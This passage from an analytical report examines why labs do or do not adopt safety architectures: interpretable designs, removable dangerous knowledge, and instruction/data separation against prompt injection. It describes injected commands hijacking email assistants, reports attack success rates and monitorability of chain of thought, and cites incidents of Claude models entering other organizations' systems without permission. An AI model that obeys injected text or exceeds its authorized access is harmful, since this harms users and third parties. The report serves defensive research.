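The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the smallest models the module held 89% of the parameters, which distorts the trend. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. By the C^(−0.05) rule used in earlier examples, that error corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute. The extrapolation is therefore too imprecise to rule out a drop in compute efficiency that would matter to a large laboratory.

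The team compared the full-size model with other open models of similar size:

| Model | Average of 7 tests, base model | Average of 6 tests, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The Steerling-8B base model scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 26%. Neither figure isolates the concept module's effect on performance, because Steerling-8B also generates text by diffusion, filling in blocks of 64 tokens over many steps, and saw little mathematics or code in pretraining. A poorly chosen training schedule also made its general knowledge decline in the second half of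 pretraining, though later training repaired this. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the module would show the module's effect, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

Users can steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. This worked poorly after pretraining. About a third of the less common concepts never activated at any strength, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than steering on combined relevance and fluency (1.156 against 1.020, on a scale from 0 to 2). Extra training that included steering raised the steering score to 1.148, about the same as prompting had scored on the model before that training.

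A more serious concern is that the concept names may be inaccurate. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to look interpretable could produce labels that don't reflect what drives its decisions. The exact split of the score addresses part of this objection, because each concept's vector does contribute the stated amount. But a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender without making the split any less exact. An AI judge gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 for how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name.

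Other designs don't use labels. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that restricts a model's internal states to a fixed set of learned codes, many of which are understandable. Researchers have tested it only on fairly small models.

### The case for analyzing ordinary models instead

A developer can avoid all these drawbacks by training the best model it can and studying it afterward. This works on existing models, and the developer can switch to a better tool without retraining the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

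Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = TopK(Ex + b)
x ≈ Df + c

The matrix E scores every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix D then rebuilds the vector from the remaining scores. Both b and c are learned constants. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to x as possible. In the earlier example of superposition, an ideal autoencoder would recover the three separate features from the layer's two numbers.

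Autoencoders may be unnecessary for some purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on the neurons of ordinary models can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits. A circuit with few neurons is easier to study, though each neuron in it may still have several meanings.

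Supporters of interpretable design reply that these tools reconstruct a model imperfectly and may describe features it doesn't use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that partly random autoencoders can match fully trained ones on some tests. It argues more broadly that nothing in ordinary training pushes a model toward an internal structure that people can describe.

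It is usually impossible to check whether an autoencoder has found a model's true features, because nobody knows what they are. Korznikov and colleagues could check this in their sparse model because each layer is built to output a sum of 8 known vectors. The autoencoder rebuilt the output with an error of only 3.8%, but the closest feature it found to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 (an angle of about 62 degrees). Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer instead of just rebuilding its output, did better, with a similarity of 0.709 (about 45 degrees).

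This is direct evidence of a flaw, although it comes from one layer of a very small model. It also shows that analysis tools can improve without any change to the models themselves. Both approaches can still lead to what Barez and colleagues call false confidence from partial understanding, because an autoencoder can miss features, SoLU can hide them, and a concept module can mislabel them.

The two approaches also overlap. Steerling's concept module is much like an autoencoder trained together with the model, and OpenAI's bridges let researchers use an interpretable model to study an ordinary one. Closed companies publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to know whether any frontier model uses one of these designs. Gao and colleagues propose a narrower use of weight sparsity that would need far less compute. A laboratory could train a sparse model to match a frontier model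 only on a few important tasks, such as those involving deception, without changing the frontier model's architecture.

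## Architectures that confine dangerous knowledge or separate instructions from data

A developer can control some of what a model does without understanding how the rest of it works. Some designs store dangerous knowledge in parameters that the developer can delete before release. Others mark which parts of a prompt are instructions, so the model is less likely to follow commands that appear in a document.

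### The limits of filtering

Knowledge of viruses can help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to start an epidemic. Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that block dangerous answers, but the knowledge remains in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier and train the refusals away.

Leading developers therefore increasingly filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data. The filters are cheap but imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a biology filter that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would keep more useful science but miss more dangerous text.

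### Gradient routing

With gradient routing, a developer trains on the dangerous text but chooses which parameters learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied gradients by a mask on their way back through the network. If v is one part of the network and feeds into other parts u, its gradient for one training example is

gradient(v) = Σ α(v, u) × gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v, with the sum over all u

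The developer sets the weights α for each example. If they are all 1, training is ordinary. If one is 0, the model learns nothing from that example through the corresponding connection. Masking with these weights leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

To remove a topic, the team added extra neurons to some layers. Whenever the model trained on chosen tokens about the topic, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons learned most of the material. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other text to repair the damage.

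The team tested ways to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. When they labeled every story on the topic, removal by filtering best survived retraining. When they left some of those stories unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model became worse at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Labeled examples create useful features in the extra neurons, and the network then also uses those features on unlabeled examples about the same topic. This lowers the loss on those examples, which weakens the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the topic. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most closely associated with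 that number.

In their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially harmed ordinary ability more. After a short repair and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above on web text. The model was still missing some of the biology, but two documents are a mild test of how easily it can relearn it.

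### Selective gradient masking

Shilov's team, which included researchers at Anthropic, developed a stricter version in December 2025. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons in every block for the target topic, and treated three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
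| Labeled as safe | Set to zero | Active and updated |
| Unlabeled | Active and updated | Active and updated |

The first rule keeps the topic out of the general parameters, and the second trains those parameters to work without the reserved ones. The program calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones, which disturbs training less than blocking them during the calculation. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

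The team first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the general parameters. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

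In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with two filters and with RMU, a standard unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to a topic. They then retrained each model on biology until it matched an ordinary model. The last two columns show how much each method raised or lowered the effective compute behind the model's other knowledge.

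| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million | +10% | −7% |
| Filter for biology and related sciences | 92 million | +15% | −67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | −5% | −38% |

Relearning the biology took seven times as long after masking as after RMU, but hardly longer than after simple filtering. Filtering also improved general knowledge, because it freed compute for training on other text. On a $500 million training run, masking would waste about $25 million compared with no protection, and more compared with filtering. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, probably far more than dangerous material would in practice, so filtering's advantage in general knowledge would likely be smaller in a real model.

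In this experiment, the biology-only filter seems to offer the better trade-off. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to do better in frontier models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. The leakage results make that plausible, but their largest model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

### Several versions from one training run

A company could keep the reserved parameters for vetted customers, such as biosecurity laboratories, and delete them for everyone else. Shilov's standard settings were poor for this, because even the full model learned biology only as well as a model trained with 85% less compute. Looser masks cut that penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved parameters still raised it to 88%.

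Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made separate versions the main goal. They added four small modules to each feed-forward layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. A layer's output is

core(x) + Σ m_i × module_i(x)

where x is the layer's input and the company sets each m_i to 1 or 0 for a given customer. Four modules allow 16 combinations. To produce just five of them by filtering, a company would have to train five models, so a $500 million project would cost $2.5 billion.

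The modular models had results close to those of filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the team labeled only half of the training data, an 800-million-parameter modular model had as much knowledge of the removed topics as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model had as much as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

But a simpler method did about as well when all the labels were present. The team trained a model on filtered data, then fine-tuned a small adapter for each topic. Adapters interfered with one another when several were active, while modules didn't. A company that needs only a few versions might still choose adapters and leave its architecture alone. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their method would take significant effort to put into production and that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

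Developers of large open models already use mixtures of experts, in which individual experts can be removed. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used this structure to move knowledge within finished models without pretraining them again. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that dangerous text activated most relative to ordinary text. They then trained the models further, updating only the copies on dangerous text and only the originals on ordinary text. Finally, they deleted the copies and used a light round of RMU to remove some of the dangerous knowledge that remained.

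In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing scores 25%. Its general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of other text, the hazardous biology score rose only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. The result was weaker in another model, Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

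Jin and colleagues left the removable experts in place during this fine-tuning and deleted them afterward. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can keep training its own model without restoring much of the knowledge. It doesn't show how easily someone with only the public version could restore that knowledge.

Researchers have also tested related methods on larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments that route unwanted behavior into removable adapters, using models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. No leading company is known to have used any of these methods to confine dangerous knowledge in a model it offers to customers.

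A company that serves a model on its own machines can offer two versions much more cheaply, by switching off a classifier for vetted customers and leaving it on for everyone else. Open-weight developers can't do this, so they have more reason to remove the knowledge itself. Reflection, which makes Beam, has investigated the cheapest way to remove it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested existing methods for removing abilities from finished models and concluded that these methods can't yet support the case for a safe open-weight release on their own.

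### Why a model may obey a document

An assistant that summarizes email has to read messages from strangers. If a message contains a command, the model may carry it out instead of summarizing the message, a failure known as prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) links this failure to the use of the same embedding table for trusted and untrusted tokens. The word "delete" enters the first layer as the same vector whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

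Developers usually put markers around each part of the prompt and train the model to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that markers and warnings are useful but don't create a hard security boundary.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the distinction into every token. Their model learns one vector for each of four roles (system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output) and adds it to the token's embedding:

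input = token vector + role vector

For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, this adds only 16,384 parameters. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with and without role vectors, on ordinary examples and on a set that included injected commands for the model to ignore. They then measured the share of injected commands each version resisted.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Attacks like those in the special training set | Less similar attacks |
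|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Markers | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary | Role vectors | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| With injected commands | Markers | 99.2% | 82.9% |
| With injected commands | Role vectors | 99.8% | 90.3% |

Training alone helped far more than the new architecture did. Role vectors still helped against less similar attacks, cutting the remaining failures from about 17% to 10%. Scores on a general instruction-following test changed by at most 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues warn that the method offers little protection against attackers who adapt to it.

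### Rotating the data

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that their version of role vectors improved resistance to attacks by only about 1 percentage point over markers. Wu's team had measured a gain of almost 16 points on the same model and type of attack. The two teams used different versions of the training data, and no published test explains the gap. The discrepancy resembles the failures to transfer that Narang and colleagues found among changes made for performance.

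ASIDE adds no parameters. It rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation turns an embedding of (3, 1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, −5, 2), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate, so a stranger can't mark the text of an email as an instruction. The team converted existing models by adding the rotation and fine-tuning for at most three hours on eight chips.

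To measure separation, they placed an unrelated command either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it obeys the command in the first case and ignores it in the second. These are the results for four of the six models:

| Model | Markers | Role vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
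| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Rotation may work better because it keeps instructions and data distinct in later layers. In the first layer, a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly with either rotation or role vectors, but in later layers its accuracy with role vectors fell to about what it was with markers. The rotated embedding itself also seems to cause the improvement, since the model obeyed injected commands almost twice as often when the team gave them the unrotated embedding in an otherwise identical test.

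Across the six models, rotation cut the average success rate of commands hidden in ordinary text from 14.7% to 4.9%. In another test, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. This is a large improvement, but it does not reliably block attacks. If each attempt independently had a 4.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

The effect on ordinary ability was mostly small. Scores on the general instruction-following test changed by −2.7 to +2.1 points. But Mistral 7B carried out only 25% of the legitimate commands in the separation test, down from 45%, so it may resist injected commands partly because it obeys fewer commands overall. Zverev and colleagues call Mistral the only exception, although Llama 3.1 8B also dropped from 70% to 63%.

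They left examples of injected commands out of the training data to isolate the effect of the architecture. Companies already train on such examples, so they need to know how much rotation would add to that training. The experiments also covered only single exchanges, while an agent may take hundreds of steps and read its own earlier output.

### Which benefit a company can sell

Preventing prompt injection has obvious commercial value, because customers will notice if an assistant follows a stranger's instructions. Few customers would notice that a chatbot knows less about dangerous viruses, and the scientists who did would mostly see it as a defect. A company makes money from removable knowledge only if it can sell the full version to customers it would otherwise turn away, or release a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

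Marking data is also much easier to try. It needs no new pretraining and no change to the attention or feed-forward layers, though the serving software has to track the role of every token. But no major released model is known to use role vectors or rotation. Companies may doubt that the gain over training alone would persist in a large model.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some of the problem unsolved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent can ignore every command in a document and still pass harmful data from it to another program. Software outside the model can address this by limiting what untrusted text may influence, such as which payments an agent can make. A company can also use these controls with a model it rents, whereas changing the embeddings requires access to the model itself.

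## What a safety-motivated architecture would need in order to be adopted

Companies have adopted some form of all six changes made for capability or cost. But as far as outsiders know, no leading company sells a model with an interpretable architecture, removable dangerous knowledge or a separate encoding for untrusted text. These safety designs differ from the successful changes in several ways, not all of them technical.

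### The eight cases compared

| Change | Gain | Who benefits | Cost of a trial | Do small tests predict large ones? | Existing kernels work? | Can convert a trained model? | First large sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Fewer failed runs; RMSNorm about 7% faster | Developer | Very low | For pre-norm, yes; for HybridNorm, no | Yes | Rarely needed | OpenAI (GPT-2) |
| Rotary embeddings | Multiplier of about 1.3 to 1.4 | Developer | Very low | Yes | Yes | Can extend to longer texts | Google (PaLM) |
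| Gates and mixtures of experts | Multiplier of about 1.2 for gates, 2 or more for experts | Developer, and users through lower prices | Low for gates, high for experts | Yes, but experts may gain more at scale | Gates yes, experts no | Usually trained from the start | Google |
| Cheaper attention | Smaller cache, or less of it to read | Company serving the model, users with long texts | Moderate | Poorly, if the texts are short | Grouped queries yes, linear layers no | Often, for 5 to 6% of the original training | Meta, DeepSeek, MiniMax |
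| Several residual streams | Multiplier of about 1.16 after slowdowns | Developer | High | Partly; instability appeared at 27 billion parameters | No | Not shown | DeepSeek |
| Recurrent depth | More depth from the same weights | Developer | Moderate | Unclear | Mostly | Possibly | OpenAI (reportedly), Z.ai |
| Interpretable designs | Easier analysis, at 1 to 1,000 times the compute | Developer, users, public | High | No; SoLU's benefit faded | SoLU yes, sparse weights no | Only through bridges | None known |
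| Confined knowledge, marked data | Fewer dangerous abilities, fewer successful injections | Public, customers | High for confinement, low for marking | Unknown | Mostly | Marking yes, confinement partly | None known |

Pre-norm and gated activations are the clearest examples of changes that spread on merit. Developers could measure the benefit in a small model and get it with a few lines of code. Rotary embeddings also started with a measured gain, but many developers then copied them from Llama without publishing a comparison. Imitation also explains why most gates use Swish even though GELU works about equally well.

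How well an architecture fits existing hardware explains delays in its adoption better than it explains whether it is eventually adopted. Mixtures of experts, linear attention and hyper-connections needed more memory, better software or longer texts before they could spread, and recurrent depth became attractive only when storing a model's weights had become a serious constraint. All four had merit, but how useful they were depended on which resources were scarce at the time.

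Companies haven't adopted SoLU, role vectors or rotated embeddings, probably because they expect too little benefit or aren't sure that the benefit would persist in a large model. All three run well on ordinary chips, so among the safety designs, hardware is a good explanation only for the absence of weight-sparse models. Lock-in doesn't explain the absence of the other three either, since a company can rotate its embeddings whatever its rivals do.

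None of the eight cases is a good example of permanent lock-in, but the sample is biased. Six of them are well documented because they succeeded. If lock-in had stopped a promising design early, there would be no large model of it to study.

### How much benefit a company needs

The adoption rule compares the compute that a change saves with the cost of switching and the added risk of failure. A safety-motivated architecture needs one more term, V, for the value of its safety benefits to the company itself. The company adopts it if

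V + C(1 − 1/m) > K + pL

With the same illustrative figures as before, C is $500 million, K is $5 million and pL is $3 million. The table shows how large V must be.

| Compute multiplier | Extra compute | Benefit the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | None | $8 million |
| 0.99 | $5 million | $13 million |
| 0.95 | $26 million | $34 million |
| 0.80 | $125 million | $133 million |
| 0.01 | $49.5 billion | $49.5 billion |

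Selective gradient masking had a multiplier of roughly 0.95 for general knowledge in its small-scale test, and the optimistic estimate for weight-sparse models is 0.01. Better kernels or a somewhat lower risk of failure could decide whether a company adopts a design in the first four rows, but would make no difference for one in the last row.

Serving costs can matter more than training costs. If a design with a multiplier of 0.95 also raised a $1 billion serving bill by 5%, the company would need another $50 million of benefit, or $84 million in total.

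A less efficient design also delays a laboratory's progress. If the laboratory's effective compute triples every year, a multiplier of 0.95 puts it about 17 days behind a rival, and a multiplier of 0.01 puts it more than four years behind. A company might accept a 17-day delay for a safer model, but it couldn't remain a leading developer if it fell four years behind.

### Why the benefit to society isn't enough

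An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction. A factory that filters its smoke pays for the filter, but its neighbors get most of the benefit. AI safety has the same problem when a model could harm people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

Suppose a new architecture lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. Its expected benefit to society is $5 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected saving is at most $250 million, even if a court would certainly hold it responsible. If the company thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, its expected saving falls to $25 million. It would then reject a design that costs $34 million, even though the benefit to society is almost 150 times the cost.

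These probabilities are invented, but real companies' possible losses do have a ceiling, and courts may not make them pay for all the harm they cause. A company that pays for a safer architecture also protects itself only from accidents with its own model, and a rival's model could still cause the same disaster.

Rivals also learn from the first adopter's experience without paying for it. An efficiency gain usually saves the first adopter enough money to justify the risk anyway, but a safety design may offer no such saving.

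### Benefits a company can keep

Some safety benefits reach the company that pays for them. For example, an architecture that makes errors easier to trace could save engineers' time. If a laboratory has 500 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, saving 7% of their time is worth $35 million a year, about enough to pay for the design with a multiplier of 0.95. Interpretable designs haven't yet shown such a saving. OpenAI's researchers took about a day to explain one small circuit in a weight-sparse model.

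Reliability is easier to sell because customers will pay more for an email assistant that ignores commands from strangers, and a company can measure how often attacks succeed. Companies also bear some of the harm when their models misbehave. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An architecture that prevented such incidents would spare its developer investigations, embarrassment and possible damages.

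Easier compliance could become a stronger reason to adopt an architecture. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. A design that made it easier to show why a model is safe could shorten such an inquiry. If a delayed release would cost a company $200 million, a design that lowered the chance of delay by 17 percentage points would be worth $34 million to it.

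How much a company gains by avoiding liability depends on the law. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one after recent incidents with AI agents. In the earlier example, raising the chance of having to pay from one in ten to one in five would raise the company's expected saving from $25 million to $50 million, which alone would make the design profitable. Stricter liability law can therefore encourage safer architectures without mentioning them, though it can't make a company pay more than it has.

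### The alignment tax can be negative

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up for safety. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in benchmark scores after safety training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition, which assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in a model's internal vectors and a capability, such as mathematics, to another.

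Let α be the angle between the two directions, and let B be the greatest distance that safety training may move the vectors. If capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

| Angle | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.87B |

The maximum gain in safety is B at every angle. At 120 degrees, a developer can get 87% of that gain without losing any capability. At 60 degrees, the change that most improves safety also improves capability. Young derives a similar result and calls it a negative tax.

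Young's "tax rate" for a single capability is cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. Squaring removes the sign of cos α, so the rate can be the same whether a safety measure improves a product or damages it. A company would need to know which it does when deciding whether to adopt the measure.

Part of the tax may also shrink as models grow. Superposition makes unrelated features overlap in a narrow model, so changing one can disturb another. If feature directions are random, this accidental part of the rate is about n/d, where n is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the width of the vectors. With 100 capabilities, it falls from 0.1 at a width of 1,000 to 0.01 at a width of 10,000. The part that comes from a real connection between safety and capability remains.

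The theory describes small changes to the vectors of an existing model, so it doesn't predict how much performance a new architecture would lose. But it suggests that a small test could exaggerate the performance loss from safety.

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competitive pressure to release new models has already given laboratories strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Its main example is Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behavior in a model. Another model then scores the behavior. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called Petri the first alignment metric his team could optimize. Rinehart reports that misalignment fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not at xAI.

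This is reasonable evidence that companies will invest in safety when they can measure it and benefit from it, but it is less encouraging for new architectures. A company that wants a better audit score will choose the cheapest way to get one, which is usually more training or better data, so a new architecture has to improve on what those methods already achieve. Role vectors, for instance, added little protection against familiar attacks once a model had trained on examples of injected commands.

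### Reducing the cost to almost nothing

One way to overcome the externality is to make a safety design so easy to adopt that even a small benefit to the developer justifies it. Developers will adopt modest improvements that take only a few lines of code, as they did with normalization. But SoLU with its added LayerNorm imposed almost no penalty and didn't spread, and rotating the embeddings of untrusted text requires no extra parameters. Ease of adoption doesn't help if nobody has shown a benefit in a large model.

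Better evidence may be surprisingly cheap. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. On chips that perform 400 trillion operations per second in practice and cost $2 an hour, this would cost about $67,000. Guide Labs could have trained a version of Steerling-8B without the concept module for about the same amount. Training a pair of 70-billion-parameter models, one with a safety design and one without, would cost about $1.6 million at 1.4 trillion tokens each. Staff and failed attempts would add to these costs.

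A government or foundation could pay for such tests and publish the results. Laboratories would then not have to wait for a rival to provide the evidence. This approach suits designs that are already cheap and fairly promising. It would do little for weight-sparse models, because their high cost is already well established.

### Converting trained models

Converting a trained model would let a company test a safety design without risking a full pretraining run, as it did for grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's sparse selection. The company could also compare the converted model directly with the original.

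The saving from converting an existing model depends on how much retraining it needs. Retraining that takes 5% of a $500 million run costs $25 million. With a switching cost of $5 million and no risk to the original model, the company still needs about $30 million of benefit, not much less than the $34 million for a new model with a multiplier of 0.95. Converting a model to use rotated embeddings is far cheaper. The ASIDE team's longest fine-tuning run took three hours on eight chips, or about $50 at the same hourly rate. Fine-tuning a frontier model would cost more, but probably still less than changing the serving software.

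But conversion seems to work best, as with attention, when the new design keeps most of the old calculation. Rotation changes only the input and converts well. Moving dangerous knowledge into removable experts worked in one finished model and much less well in another. Nobody has converted a dense model into an equally capable weight-sparse one, and bridges only connect the two models.

### Combining safety with an efficiency gain

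A design that is both safer and more efficient avoids the externality. With a multiplier of 1.05, it saves $24 million of compute and costs $8 million to adopt, so a company gains $16 million even if it places no value on safety.

A safety-motivated architecture could build on mixtures of experts, which developers already use to save compute. The same structure could hold removable knowledge or supply the many rarely active neurons that made a small model easier to interpret. Modular pretraining could also reduce the number of training runs, though ordinary adapters may do so without a new architecture.

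Companies can also adopt the efficient part of such a design without the safety feature. For example, every large laboratory can use a mixture of experts without reserving any experts for dangerous knowledge. An efficiency gain is a dependable way to get the safety feature adopted only if removing the feature would also remove the gain.

The readable chain of thought is the best existing example of a feature that improves both safety and performance. Developers trained models to write it because it improved their answers, and it also made the models easier to monitor. But a safety property that spreads because it is profitable can disappear when something else becomes more profitable. Recurrent depth shows this risk, because once developers found it useful to do more computation between tokens, they had no economic reason to preserve the readable text.

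### How a law changed car engines

Governments can also require safety. In 1970 the United States amended the Clean Air Act to make carmakers cut three pollutants by 90% within about five years. No car on sale could meet these limits. Engineers had known since the 1950s about catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones, but drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner air that mostly benefited other people.

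The table gives the limits in grams per mile. Carmakers had already made some reductions by 1970, so the total cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide was more than 90%.

| Pollutant | Typical car before controls | Target under the 1970 law | Limit for 1975 models | Year the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 10.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 84 | 3.4 | 15 | 1981 |
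| Nitrogen oxides | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1994 |

The carmakers asked for more time. William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused in 1972, but a court made him reconsider, and in 1973 he postponed the targets by a year. He set temporary limits that were still strict enough that carmakers put catalytic converters on most 1975 models. Congress and the EPA then allowed further delays. The targets for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five and six years late, and the target for nitrogen oxides took effect 18 years late.

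Lead in gasoline ruins a catalyst, so the EPA also required large filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Without this rule, few drivers would have bought cars that needed unleaded fuel, and few stations would have sold it before those cars were on the road, a difficulty that Katz and Shapiro's theory describes. A safety architecture that needed new chips or serving software might require similar help.

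The law limited what came out of the exhaust pipe and left the design to the manufacturers. Honda met the 1975 limits with a different engine and no catalytic converter. Manufacturers later replaced the first catalysts with a type that also removed nitrogen oxides. Engineers had made engines less efficient to meet earlier limits, and catalysts had the commercial benefit of letting them retune those engines for efficiency.

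The limits applied to every company selling cars in the country, so no manufacturer lost customers to a dirtier competitor. This is the main advantage of a legal requirement over a voluntary standard. A national AI law would give companies less of this protection if foreign competitors could offer models to the same customers without obeying it.

Cars and language models differ in two important ways. An inspector can measure grams of carbon monoxide, but there is no agreed unit for how well people understand a model. Carmakers also had a working technology and needed a reason to install it. The same may be true of marking untrusted text, since the method exists and seems cheap. But a law requiring interpretability might demand something that nobody knows how to build at an acceptable cost.

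### Whether current policy reaches architecture

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, a company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump said companies should police themselves.

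In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord covers how companies supervise a model but not how they design it. A company could include an architectural change among its technical controls, but it could also meet the commitment with monitoring software.

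The main bills before Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Possible effect on architecture |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | Rewards designs that are easier to evaluate |
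| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Rewards designs that make approval more likely |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, developer liability | Could restrict a design that weakens oversight |

The last column is an inference, since none of the three appears to mention a type of architecture. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating architecture. It would let a government body require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues read the oversight power mainly as a way to stop fully automated AI research. A regulator might also try to use that power against a model whose reasoning nobody could follow.

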